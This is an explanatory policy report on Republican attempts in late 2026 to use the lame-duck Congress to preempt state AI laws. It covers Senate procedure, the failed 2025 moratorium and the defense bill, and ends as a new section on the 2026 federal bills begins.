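# The Republican attempt to lock in light AI regulation before the Democratic Congress of 2027

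## How can a departing majority bind the next Congress on AI?

In the closing weeks of 2026, Republicans in the United States Congress set out to write a light approach to AI regulation into federal law before they lose control of both houses. Democrats won 260 of the 435 House seats in the midterm elections of 3 November, according to a report published on 4 December (Lee, 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*). No party had won a majority that large since Democrats took 267 seats in 1990. Two Louisiana districts hold runoffs on 12 December (Skinner, 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*), so the final figure will be between 260 and 262. Democrats also took nine Senate seats from Republicans. *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska* (Altimari and Lesniewski, 2026) puts the new Democratic caucus, including any independents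 who sit with the party, at 56 of the 100 senators.

The new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Until then the old one keeps all its powers, and members who have lost their seats can still vote. Henderson's *Lame Duck Session Begins* (2026) defines the lame-duck session as the period between Election Day and the swearing-in of the next Congress. Republicans control both houses throughout the session. *GOP Congress faces funding deadline, farm bill, lengthy to-do list* (News From The States, 2026) described a five-week schedule starting on 9 November.

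In such sessions, a losing party is tempted to settle issues before the new Congress takes over. In October, before the election, WilmerHale's *Lame Duck, High Stakes* (2026), a law firm's alert to its clients, predicted that the loss of either chamber would increase the pressure to act before January. Its example was the federal debt limit, which Republicans might raise in December so that Democrats could not demand concessions for raising it later. The reasoning behind the AI effort is similar.

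### Light regulation and preemption

Light regulation puts few binding duties on AI developers and relies on voluntary commitments and existing law. Supporters call it "light-touch", and critics call it weak. Londono (2026) uses "light-touch" in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. In a hypothetical case, a state worries about chatbots that contribute to serious injuries. Under light regulation, the state creates no new reporting duty. Companies promise to disclose such cases, and if one of them deceives its customers about the danger, the state's attorney general sues under ordinary consumer-protection law.

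Suppose the state goes further and requires a company to report every such injury within three days. Whether that rule has any effect depends on preemption, which is when federal law displaces state law. Under the Constitution, valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law, and Congress can also explicitly bar states from regulating a subject at all. If Congress barred states from imposing reporting duties on chatbot companies, the three-day rule would stay in the state's code, but nobody could enforce it.

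Congress can make a preemption clause broad or narrow, permanent or temporary, and may or may not replace the state duty with a federal one. The table shows how the main variants would affect the three-day rule.

| Federal law | Meaning | What happens to the three-day rule |
|---|---|---|
| Federal ceiling | A federal rule that forbids states to demand more than it does | Congress sets a limit of 30 days and lets no state go below it. The company has 30 days. |
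| Federal floor | A federal minimum that leaves stricter state rules in force | Congress sets a limit of 30 days. The company must still report within three days in this state, and within 30 days in states that have no rule. |
| Moratorium | A ban for a set period on passing or enforcing state AI laws | Congress sets a period of five years. The company owes the state no report until the five years are over. |

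Legislators often narrow a preemption clause with a carve-out, which exempts a kind of state law. A carve-out for child protection might preserve the three-day rule for injuries to minors.

A party that wants light regulation to last needs a vote in Congress to preempt state laws. Congress can keep federal duties few by passing nothing, which is not hard with a sympathetic president in office. But state legislatures can still impose binding duties of their own, and only federal law can stop them across the whole country.

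### Why a statute can outlast its majority

No Congress can bind a later one, because the later one can repeal any statute. But if a departing majority passes a bill and the president signs it, the law stays in force until opponents assemble the votes to repeal it. Any bill that has not passed by 3 January expires with the old Congress and must be reintroduced.

Repealing a law takes the same steps as passing one, so both houses must approve the same text and the president must sign it. If the president vetoes the repeal, two-thirds of each house can override him. At full attendance, that means 290 of the 435 House members. Democrats will have 260 to 262, so they would need 28 to 30 Republicans, or about one House Republican in six. The Senate would need 67 votes, 11 more than the Democratic caucus will have, so a quarter of the 44 Republican senators would have to vote against their own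 president. Absences would lower these numbers a little, because an override needs two-thirds of only the members who vote.

President Trump will be able to veto bills throughout the next Congress, which runs from January 2027 to 3 January 2029, because his term ends on 20 January 2029. A preemption law that he signed in December 2026 could therefore stand for about 25 months against a Democratic majority, unless he agreed to repeal it or enough Republicans joined Democrats to override his veto. After that, its survival would depend on who won the 2028 elections. A moratorium of one or two years would expire while Trump still had the veto, but one of five or ten years would still be in force when the next president took office and could be repealed then.

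An executive order can't protect the policy beyond a president's own term, because a successor can revoke it with a signature. A statute therefore appeals to anyone who wants the policy to survive a change of president as well as a change of Congress.

### The votes Republicans need now

A bill is easier to pass in the House than in the Senate. On 3 December the House had 219 Republicans, counting one independent on their side, and 213 Democrats, with three seats vacant. If every member votes, a bill needs 217 votes, so Republicans can lose two of their own and still pass one without Democratic support. Losing a third would produce a tie, which defeats the bill.

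Most legislation faces a higher bar in the Senate, where a minority can hold up a bill by refusing to end debate, a tactic called the filibuster. Ending debate takes a separate vote, called cloture, which needs three-fifths of the Senate, or 60 of 100 senators. Mesa points out in *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle* that 41 senators can therefore block a bill that a majority supports. Republicans hold 53 seats, so they need seven Democrats to vote for cloture, plus one more for each Republican who votes no.

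Winners of special elections can take office before January, so the count could have changed already, but it had not by 6 December. Two of the November Senate races were special elections. In Florida the Republican Ashley Moody kept the seat (Hubbard, *Ashley Moody wins Florida 2026 Senate election*). In Ohio the Democrat Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted, a Republican whom the governor had appointed when JD Vance left the seat to become vice president. Husted's term runs to 15 December under state law, and Ohio's secretary of state intends to let him serve it out, according to the Marietta Times' *Ohio's US Senator-elect Sherrod Brown could get an early start in Washington* (2026). Brown (2026) wrote in *Answering your questions*, a post for supporters, that the Senate has to be in session to swear him in. If it adjourns before 15 December, Brown must wait until 3 January.

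Once Brown is sworn in, Republicans drop to 52 seats and need eight Democrats for cloture. Government funding runs out on 11 December, four days before Husted's term ends, so a vote held by that deadline would take place with 53 Republicans in the Senate. If the session runs longer, later votes may take place with only 52.

The seven or eight Democrats whose votes Republicans need have a good reason to refuse. From January their party will decide which bills reach the floor of either house, so Democrats can protect state AI laws from a preemption statute by doing nothing. Republicans would have to offer them something worth having now, and they can offer Trump's signature. Londono noted that many members of the new Congress want heavy AI regulation, but that any bill must survive a veto from an administration that prefers a light touch. A Democrat who wants some federal duties on AI companies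 before 2029 will have to bargain with Trump, and might accept a deal in December. But that Democrat would lose little by waiting a month, when the party will have 56 senators instead of 47 and a stronger bargaining position.

Republicans could also try to change the filibuster rule. A simple majority can lower the threshold by setting a new precedent, which senators call the nuclear option. Democrats did this for most presidential nominees in 2013, and Republicans did it for Supreme Court nominees in 2017. Trump pressed Senate Republicans in September to abolish the filibuster altogether, according to Charles (2026) in *Trump Just Issued a Dire Warning to Senate Republicans Over Filibuster*, on the conservative site Townhall. After the election, *Democrats may have accidentally triggered Republicans to abolish filibuster*, on the right-leaning site Just the News, speculated that they might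 do so before January. This looks unlikely. By 1 December the Senate Republican leader, John Thune, was asking Democrats to preserve the filibuster, so he had little reason to abolish it first. Becker (2026) reported his request in *Thune Begs in Humiliating Fashion After Schumer Makes Devastating Announcement*, on RedState, a partisan site with little sympathy for Thune's approach.

Thune has a clear interest in the filibuster. Its 60-vote threshold now obstructs a preemption law, but would help protect one from January, when Democrats will be four votes short of cloture. Democrats disagree about whether to keep the filibuster, as Greene described in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (2026). Their leader, Chuck Schumer, has refused to commit, and on 1 December he defeated a challenge from Senator Chris Van Hollen, who wanted to abolish it. Once a preemption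 law is enacted, though, the veto would protect it more strongly than the filibuster. *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (Independent Voter News, 2026) made the general point that, with Trump in the White House, even the most sweeping reform could have no effect until 2029.

### Three routes to passage

Sponsors can bring preemption to the floor as **a separate bill**, on which each house votes openly. This gives legislators the most room to write definitions and carve-outs, but it also gives opponents the most chances to block the bill. In the Senate, the bill needs 60 votes. After a senator files for cloture, the Senate normally waits for a day of session to pass before voting, and if the vote succeeds, opponents can use up to 30 more hours. They can demand all of this twice, first on the motion to take up the bill and then on the bill itself. On 30 November, Political Wire's *Congress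 Strains to Finish Lame-Duck Business* (2026), quoting Politico, reported that Congress had less than three weeks left on its schedule. Its examples of bills competing for that time covered farming, permitting, college athletics and stock trading by members of Congress. AI was not among them, though Politico did not present the list as complete.

**A rider on a must-pass bill.** A rider is a clause that legislators add to a bill on another subject, preferably one that Congress can hardly let fail. Congress had two such bills in December 2026: the government funding bill and the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill. The Senate still needs 60 votes, but a Democrat who would vote against preemption on its own may not be willing to shut down the government or sink the defense bill to stop it. But Republicans also need Democratic votes for the underlying bill,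 so Democratic negotiators can insist that the rider come out before the final text reaches the floor. From January, Democrats can use riders against Trump, because a president has to sign or veto a bill whole.

**Budget reconciliation** is a special procedure for bills on spending and taxes. Both houses first adopt a budget resolution that instructs committees to draft changes. Senate rules limit debate on the resulting bill to 20 hours, so a simple majority can pass it without a cloture vote. Republicans hold 53 seats and Vice President Vance can break a tie, so they could lose three of their own senators and still pass a bill without Democratic votes.

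Reconciliation restricts what a bill may contain. Under the Byrd rule, any senator can object to a provision that does not change federal spending or revenue, or that changes them only incidentally to some other purpose. If the objection succeeds, keeping the provision takes 60 votes. A plain ban on state AI laws does not change spending or revenue, so its drafters have to tie it to something that does, such as a federal grant reserved for states that agree not to enforce their AI laws. This is a weaker form of preemption, since a state willing to give up the grant could keep its laws. Congress would also need weeks to adopt a new budget resolution and draft a bill under it, and it had few left. Republicans tried this route in 2025, when they had months, and the Senate struck the moratorium from the bill.

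## What did Republicans do between the election and early December 2026?

The claim that Republicans were trying to beat the January deadline comes from the Russian business daily Vedomosti, which published *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* ("Republicans in the US are trying to entrench weak AI regulation", 2026) on 24 November, three weeks after the election. According to the subheading, they want to do so before the Democratic Congress begins its session. Neither the headline nor the subheading mentions a bill, a sponsor or a vote, so "trying" could refer to a finished draft or only to a conversation among party leaders.

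Searches of American coverage up to 6 December found no post-election bill, amendment or draft that would preempt state AI laws, and no vote on one in either house. Such a text may still exist, since leaders often negotiate year-end bills in private and publish them a few days before the vote. But the public evidence does not fully support this report's title. Some in Congress had worked on preemption before the election, and Republicans had several ways to pass it afterwards, but they had not visibly tried any of them.

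### What was ready before the election

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators had a draft in September that would override state AI laws. The draft would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, so it was hardly light regulation. Republicans who wanted preemption without new federal duties would have needed a different bill.

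At the start of September, House Republicans were considering staying in session to finish work such as the annual defense policy bill, but not to work on AI (Wu, 2026, *House Republicans may stick around — but not for AI work*). Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found that Democrats generally favored stricter regulation than Republicans, but that members of each party disagreed among themselves.

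Republicans had more success at stopping bills. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A single senator's objection is normally enough to stop a bill from being fast-tracked in the Senate. That month, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said that the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on the most capable AI systems, would no longer advance.

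Faisal (2026) reports Guthrie's decision in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*, an article on a Pakistani technology site that relies partly on the New York Times. Faisal counts four frontier AI bills that stalled in committee during the two-year Congress. Several committees in each house claim authority over AI, and their leaders compete for it. That rivalry also obstructs a preemption bill, which would need either the committees' cooperation or a decision by party leaders to bypass them.

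### The party-line agenda stalls

The morning after the election, Rijo (2026) wrote in *Democrats win Congress* that the result had upended Republican plans to preempt state AI and privacy laws. This was a reasonable forecast for January, but Republicans still had two months to act. They also had a new reason to hurry, because by 7 November Democrats were planning many bills on AI and data centers for the new Congress (AsiaOne, 2026, *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress*).

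The election also gave Republicans a reason for caution. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that voters appeared to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy, citing an NBC exit poll. Republicans who voted in December to cancel state AI laws would apparently be going against what those voters wanted. Members who had lost their seats had less to fear from doing so than those who would face voters again.

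According to Rosenberg (2026), in *Republican Hopes Fade for Passing Major Lame-Duck Priorities*, many Republicans wanted to use their last weeks in power to confirm President Trump's nominees and pass a third spending bill without Democratic votes. By 19 November the Senate was confirming judges, but the rest of the agenda had stalled. Rosenberg does not mention AI in describing this agenda.

Poor attendance was one obstacle for House Republicans. Nine of them missed every vote in the week of 16 November, as did three Democrats. In early December the House had 219 Republicans and 213 Democrats, so the same absences would leave 210 on each side, and a tied vote fails. On 18 November, Republican leaders canceled a procedural vote on two of their own bills because 14 Republicans were absent. With that many absences, the early December House would have 205 Republicans voting against 213 Democrats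 if every Democrat voted. Speaker Mike Johnson called attendance "a great frustration". The House left for Thanksgiving on 19 November and did not plan to return until 30 November, so it was not sitting when the Vedomosti story appeared.

A preemption bill that Democrats opposed would therefore have been at risk even in the House, where the rules favor the majority.

The spending bill mattered more for AI because budget reconciliation was the only way to avoid a cloture vote under existing Senate rules. Trump wanted the bill to include an extra $350 billion for defense. On 18 November, Thune said it was still an "open question" whether his party had the votes, according to CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question" whether Senate GOP can pass*. Hours of Republican meetings that day produced no clear plan.

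Rosenberg describes objections from several directions:

- Budget hawks were unlikely to support the extra spending.
- Jodey Arrington, the Republican chair of the House Budget Committee, said that a Senate bill with the defense money and no spending cuts would be dead on arrival in the House.
- Offsetting cuts would probably have restarted fights within the party.
- Republicans on the appropriations committees, which write the annual funding bills, asked their colleagues to hold off so that they could negotiate with Democrats before the funding deadline.

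Arrington also said that Republican senators feared the amendment votes that come with reconciliation, because some of their own colleagues might use them to reverse the party's 2025 cuts to Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes. Any senator could also have offered an amendment to strike an AI clause, and the amendment would have passed if a few Republicans had voted with the Democrats.

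Rosenberg concluded that another reconciliation bill was increasingly unlikely, though still possible. None of the reports on the bill describes a plan to include a provision on state AI laws. Any such plan would have depended on a bill that Republicans could not agree on for reasons unrelated to those laws.

### Republicans who worked with Democrats

The Republicans who took visible steps on AI after the election were mostly seeking agreement with Democrats. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, chair of the Senate Commerce Committee and a leading supporter of preemption, spoke in November of bipartisan AI talks in 2027. Three other Republicans appear in Faisal's account, published on 27 November.

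| Republican | Step | Form it had taken |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Ted Cruz (Texas) | Spoke of bipartisan AI talks in 2027 | Stated intention |
| Representative Celeste Maloy (Utah) | Presented the SAFE AI Act on 19 November with the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer | Published outline |
| Representative Jay Obernolte (California) | Credited, with the Democrat Lori Trahan, with a revised version of the FRONTIER Act | Published outline; Obernolte's part in the revision is uncertain |
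| Senator Jim Banks (Indiana) | Urged Congress, with the Democrat Elizabeth Warren, to put tighter limits on chip exports into the defense bill | Public request |

None of these steps had led to a floor vote. The revised FRONTIER Act would move away from light regulation by requiring the largest frontier developers to submit to outside evaluations and allowing corrective orders when they left serious risks unaddressed. More than two dozen House members from both parties had joined an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to look for common ground among the proposals.

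Cruz's remark is the most informative because he would be an obvious sponsor for a preemption bill in December. From January he will be in the minority, with less control over what his committee considers. If he had expected to settle the matter in the lame-duck session, he would have had less reason to plan talks for the next one. He may have been preparing for failure while still hoping for a deal in December, so the remark does not rule out a late attempt, but it is some evidence that Republicans were not united behind a single plan.

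Participants in the bipartisan talks disagreed on whether safety testing should be mandatory and whether federal rules should override state laws. An obvious compromise would be for Democrats to accept some preemption and Republicans to accept some federal requirements. But Trump would have to sign any deal, and Faisal notes that Trump had resisted broad federal AI regulation as a threat to American competitiveness. The concessions needed to win seven Democratic senators might therefore have led him to reject the deal.

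### The defense bill

The NDAA for fiscal 2027, the budget year that began on 1 October 2026, was a more promising vehicle than a separate bill. The House and Senate had to merge their versions into one text, so negotiators could add or remove provisions outside public view.

The main dispute over AI in this bill concerned chips. The Senate's version, an amendment to the House bill, adds export controls on advanced chips, which would restrict sales abroad by companies such as Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. The controls would not set rules for how AI developers test or release their models, and they would not change state AI laws. Congress could therefore adopt strict chip controls and still regulate AI developers lightly.

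Events in early December favored supporters of the controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, came to the Capitol on 1 December for a closed-door interview with members of two House committees, according to Lau and colleagues. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* that Republicans and Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee questioned him on 3 December about national security risks from his conduct and his company's. Members of both parties said he had no credibility and called for further investigation.

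Even so, Congress had not settled the question of chip export controls by 3 December. The Washington Sun reported that month that members were waiting for a signal from the president ("Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls"). If Congress wants Trump to accept chip controls that he dislikes, he could ask for a ban on state AI laws in return, though no report describes such an offer.

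Others wanted the bill to restrain the military's own use of AI. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, asked Congress to write safeguards into the fiscal 2027 act so that the Defense Department would respect safety, ethics and its legal obligations. Like the chip controls, these safeguards would add federal rules without displacing state ones.

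The searches turned up no preemption clause in either version of the defense bill and no public request after the election to add one. Thune's comments on 3 December suggest that the opportunity was closing. He said that the bill "has come together" in a way that would let it pass if the Senate found another bill to carry it. Adding a disputed clause to a nearly settled text can lose votes that negotiators have already secured. Party leaders can still reopen a text if they want something badly enough, but Thune gave no sign of wanting to do so for AI.

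### The year-end package

Thune's intended vehicle was a combined bill that would include a stopgap to fund federal agencies temporarily, the defense bill, and possibly the farm bill. On Thursday 3 December he filed a motion to advance a shell bill, whose text the Senate would replace with the final deal. Rosenberg and Rainey do not mention state AI laws in their account of the package.

Combining the bills makes it harder to vote against a rider. A short timetable also helps the rider's sponsors, because opponents have only days to find an objectionable clause and organize against it.

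But Republicans were already making concessions to get the package through. Thune and other Senate Republicans were reportedly becoming more open to a Democratic proposal that could block money for offensive military operations against Iran and provide new funds for other needs, including munitions. It was not clear whether Trump and House Republicans would accept limits on his conduct of the war. If Republicans added preemption, they would be asking Democrats for another concession while still having to persuade their own party to accept the Iran terms. They could present preemption as compensation for those terms, but Democrats could let the talks fail and wait for January.

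Senate procedure added to the time pressure. Thune wanted to take up the package in the week of 7 December, and funding was due to run out on Friday 11 December. If the Senate held its first cloture vote on Monday evening and had to go through both rounds of debate, opponents could delay work on the bill for 30 hours, until late on Tuesday. Thune would then file for cloture again, wait through Wednesday and hold the second vote on Thursday. Another 30 hours of debate would push final passage to Friday evening, and the House would still have to vote.

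Leaders normally avoid such delays by persuading every senator to agree to a faster schedule. Any senator can refuse, including a Republican who wants to protect a state's AI laws. Sixty supporters of a preemption clause would therefore not be enough for Thune to meet the deadline comfortably. Opponents would also have to choose not to use the time available to them.

The lame-duck session could still produce laws when the parties agreed. By 3 December, Trump had signed a permitting bill, one of the measures that had competed for time in the session. Republicans were also trying to agree on a last-minute bill on stock trading by members of Congress. There was no comparable public effort on AI preemption.

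### The position on 6 December

On 6 December the House and Senate had five days until funding ran out and 28 days until the new Congress. Thune had said negotiators might release the package's text that weekend, but stressed that they were still talking. That text would be the best test of the Vedomosti report, because a preemption clause with a realistic chance of passing would probably be in it.

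If the stopgap lasts only until late December, Republicans will get one more chance to attach a rider. If it funds the government past 3 January, it will be the last must-pass bill of the session, and Democrats will control the next funding bill. Supporters of preemption would then have three weeks, including Christmas, to pass a separate bill, and would need at least seven Democratic votes for cloture.

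## Why did the attempts to override state AI laws in 2025 fail?

Republican leaders tried twice in 2025 to stop states from enforcing AI laws, while their party controlled the White House and both houses of Congress. In the summer they put a ten-year moratorium into a budget bill that needed no Democratic votes, but the moratorium failed because too few Republican senators would defend it. In the autumn they tried to add a provision overriding state AI laws to the defense bill, which needed Democratic votes, and gave up without a vote in either house.

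State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, over twice as many as in 2024, and 38 states adopted about 100 measures, according to the Cato Institute.

### The ten-year moratorium

The bill that the U.S. House of Representatives passed on 22 May 2025 would have stopped states and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. It defined an automated decision system as any process based on AI, statistics or data analysis that materially influences a human decision through a score, classification or recommendation. The ban would therefore have covered laws on landlords' tenant-screening scores as well as laws on chatbots.

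States could still have enforced laws whose main purpose was to make AI easier to deploy, such as by speeding up permits, and any provision that carried a criminal penalty. A rule requiring chatbot companies to report serious injuries within three days would have been unenforceable until 2035, unless the state made breaking it a crime.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who supported the moratorium, said that states could keep using consumer-protection laws that did not target AI, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. But the moratorium's wording left this open to dispute. It protected requirements that treated AI like comparable technology only if they were in laws whose main purpose was to promote AI, and few consumer-protection laws would meet that test.

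The House passed the bill 215 to 214. The vote is weak evidence of support for the moratorium, because members were voting on a large package of tax and spending measures that got far more attention. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried to remove the clause before the vote, but the House Rules Committee, which decides which amendments reach the floor, blocked her amendment.

### Fitting the ban into a budget bill

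In the Senate, the moratorium had to satisfy the Byrd rule, which limits what a reconciliation bill can contain. A condition on spending can satisfy the rule if it is a necessary part of the spending. The House had paired the moratorium with $500 million for the Commerce Department to modernize its computer systems. Weil (2025) argued in *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule* that nobody could credibly call a nationwide ban on state AI laws a necessary condition of that spending.

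Senator Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee chair, therefore made the ban a condition of federal broadband grants. The grants came from a $42.45 billion program to extend internet access, to which the bill would add $500 million, according to Inside Global Tech. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, approved this version on 21 June but reopened her review. Democrats and other observers feared that a state with AI laws could lose its share of the whole program. The parliamentarian's second ruling allowed the clause only if the condition was limited to the new $500 million, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025).

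That ruling allowed the moratorium to go forward but made it much weaker. The new money would come to $10 million per state if divided evenly, compared with about $850 million from the existing program. A state that valued its AI laws could turn down $10 million. Cruz's own Senate Commerce Committee called the program "optional" in *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*.

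The text did not clearly achieve this narrower version. Arnold and Bullock (2025) concluded in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* that courts would probably still apply the condition to all $42.45 billion. They also thought that companies could sue to block state laws, because the clause was worded as a prohibition and did not make loss of the grant the only penalty. Their analysis still applied to the text on 30 June, the day before the Senate voted. Axios (2025) reported that some Republican senators objected to the risk to broadband grants, which were popular in their states.

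### The deal that collapsed

Opponents needed only a simple majority to strike the clause, so four Republican votes would be enough if all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted to remove it. Four Republican senators had spoken out against the moratorium from the start, according to Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. One of them was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. If Cruz won her over without losing anyone else, the Senate would split 50 to 50 and the clause would stay.

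Cruz and Blackburn agreed on a compromise on the last weekend of June. Axios (2025) reported that it would shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's name, image and likeness. The second exemption mattered to Nashville's country music industry, which had championed Tennessee's ELVIS Act, a law against using AI to copy an artist's voice without consent.

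But the compromise protected these laws only if they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Arnold and Bullock (2025) pointed out in *The AI Moratorium* that the ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI, so its burden falls almost entirely on AI companies. They thought the carve-out would probably fail to save the laws Blackburn wanted to keep. Removing the condition would have created a problem for Cruz, because states could then have presented many kinds of AI regulation as child protection.

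Blackburn abandoned the deal on the night of Monday 30 June, less than a day after making it. She joined Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, in backing an amendment to remove the whole clause. She cited "problems with the language" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" if she had kept supporting it, and that President Trump had called it "a terrific agreement".

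The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1 at 4:24 a.m. on July 1, 2025, according to the Senate Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025). Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the wider budget bill, cast the only vote against the amendment.

Opposition to the moratorium was much weaker than the margin suggests. Cruz voted to strike his own provision. He had already withdrawn the compromise and offered to let the amendment pass by voice vote, which would have left no record of individual positions, but Blackburn asked for a roll call. By then Republican senators had nothing to gain by defending the moratorium, and voting to keep it would have put them on record against their own governors. The outcome had depended on three or four Republican votes, and only hours earlier the moratorium had seemed likely to survive.

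Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report for the Center for American Progress, also warns against reading the vote as near-unanimous opposition to preemption. Alvarez attributes the failure to how Cruz had to awkwardly rework the clause to fit the reconciliation rules. That explains why the clause threatened broadband money and why its wording was so hard to defend. But the parliamentarian had cleared it and it needed no Democratic votes, so it failed because Cruz could not keep his own party united.

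The House might also have been an obstacle. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, was among the members who said they would not support the final bill if it contained the moratorium. The House had passed the bill by one vote in May, so losing her support could have defeated it.

### What Republicans disagreed about

Supporters thought that having to follow 50 sets of rules would slow American AI companies and help China catch up. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and two White House technology advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, backed Cruz. Microsoft and Meta treated the measure as their top priority, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Obernolte argued that the moratorium would mainly help small companies, and several business groups agreed that start-ups were least able to afford lawyers in every state.

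Republican opponents also wanted to beat China, but many distrusted the companies that would benefit from the moratorium. The Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban on State AI Laws* (2025) traces this distrust to the pandemic and recent elections, when conservatives believed social media companies were suppressing their speech. On Steve Bannon's podcast, conservative activist Mike Davis urged listeners to call their senators and reject "AI amnesty". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, had first proposed the moratorium. He considered hostility to Big Tech the deciding factor in its defeat.

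Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas opposed the ban because she wanted states to keep the power to govern themselves. She led a majority of Republican governors in a letter to Congress against it. Parents whose children had died after online harm also lobbied senators. One of them, Megan Garcia of Florida, was suing a chatbot company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son.

Some of these critics opposed any preemption, while others objected only to preemption with nothing in return. Blackburn said in May that Congress could not call for a moratorium until it had passed federal protections to replace state ones. On the Senate floor, she listed failed federal bills on privacy and deepfakes and said the states had acted instead. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, wanted limited federal rules on national security and interstate commerce, with states free to handle the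 rest. A bill with real federal safeguards might have satisfied Blackburn, but it would have been less likely to satisfy a governor who objected to losing authority. It would also have imposed some of the duties the moratorium's supporters wanted to avoid.

### The defense bill

On 17 November 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said that Republican leaders were considering a ban on state AI laws in the NDAA for fiscal 2026. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that negotiators planned to finish the bill that week. Cruz soon promoted preemption language too, but neither he nor Scalise published a text.

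The next day Trump demanded a single federal standard, writing on social media, "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill". He had applied less public pressure in the summer, when Davis texted him to recommend neutrality. After the Senate removed the moratorium, the White House said Trump fully supported the bill without it.

His appeal in November did not win enough support in Congress. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat on the Commerce Committee, called the proposal "a poison pill". Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, noted that neither Senate Majority Leader John Thune nor Speaker Mike Johnson had done much to promote it. Mike Rogers, the Alabama Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, then said that the idea had "lost its momentum" and lacked support. Rogers's remarks appear in Adams (2025), *Congress Could Slip a Major AI Regulation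 Change Into the NDAA*, a 2 December article in the conservative Daily Signal. As chairman, Rogers had to get the defense bill through the House, so he had good reason to avoid a rider that could lose it votes.

Republican governors' positions on this second attempt are less clear. When asked about the proposal's return, Sanders's office praised Trump's leadership on AI and spoke of protecting Americans, but did not repeat her objection from June. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, said his state would keep regulating AI, but he was responding to the executive order against state AI laws that Trump signed on 11 December.

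Negotiators left preemption out of the final act. Its AI provisions deal with how military and intelligence agencies test and use the technology, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026). Two civil liberties groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, said that Congress had now rejected preemption twice. The second rejection was less formal because no member had to vote on preemption.

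The Senate's 60-vote threshold would probably have stopped the rider, though it never came to a vote and the exact number of opponents is unknown. With 53 seats, Republicans would have needed seven Democrats to end debate, or 11 if the four Republicans who opposed the summer moratorium had also opposed the rider. Cruz and Scalise had not publicly offered Democrats any new federal protections in exchange for preemption, and their plan to attach it to a defense bill suggests they hoped Democrats would accept it to save the rest of the bill.

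### The same obstacles a year later

In early December 2026 Republicans still had 53 senators and needed seven Democrats to reach 60 votes. Those Democrats could now refuse more easily, because they had to hold out only until their party took control of Congress on 3 January. In 2025 they could expect Republicans to control Congress for at least another year and to try again.

After the 2026 election, Republicans had more reason to hurry than a year earlier but were making less visible effort. In 2025 the House majority leader had announced a plan to put preemption in the defense bill, and the president had publicly endorsed it. This time no Republican leader was publicly asking for that, and Cruz was talking about bipartisan negotiations in 2027.

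Republicans could have used reconciliation to pass a ban without Democratic votes, as they had tried to do in the summer of 2025, but they could not agree on a new budget bill. Even if they had, the parliamentarian's earlier ruling suggested that any ban would have to be a condition of new federal funding. Republicans would then have had to choose between a small grant that states could refuse and a large one that would raise the cost of a bill their budget hawks already disliked.

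The Senate negotiators' draft of September 2026 paired preemption with new federal duties for AI companies, which made it easier to answer the complaint that Congress offered nothing in place of state laws. Such terms might win over Democrats and Republicans who shared Blackburn's concerns, but they would sacrifice the light regulation that preemption was meant to secure.

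## What would the federal bills of 2026 put in place of state law?

In 2026, members of Congress worked on at least three proposals to override state AI laws. Each would also impose new federal duties on the companies that build the most capable models, so none would give supporters of light regulation everything they wanted.

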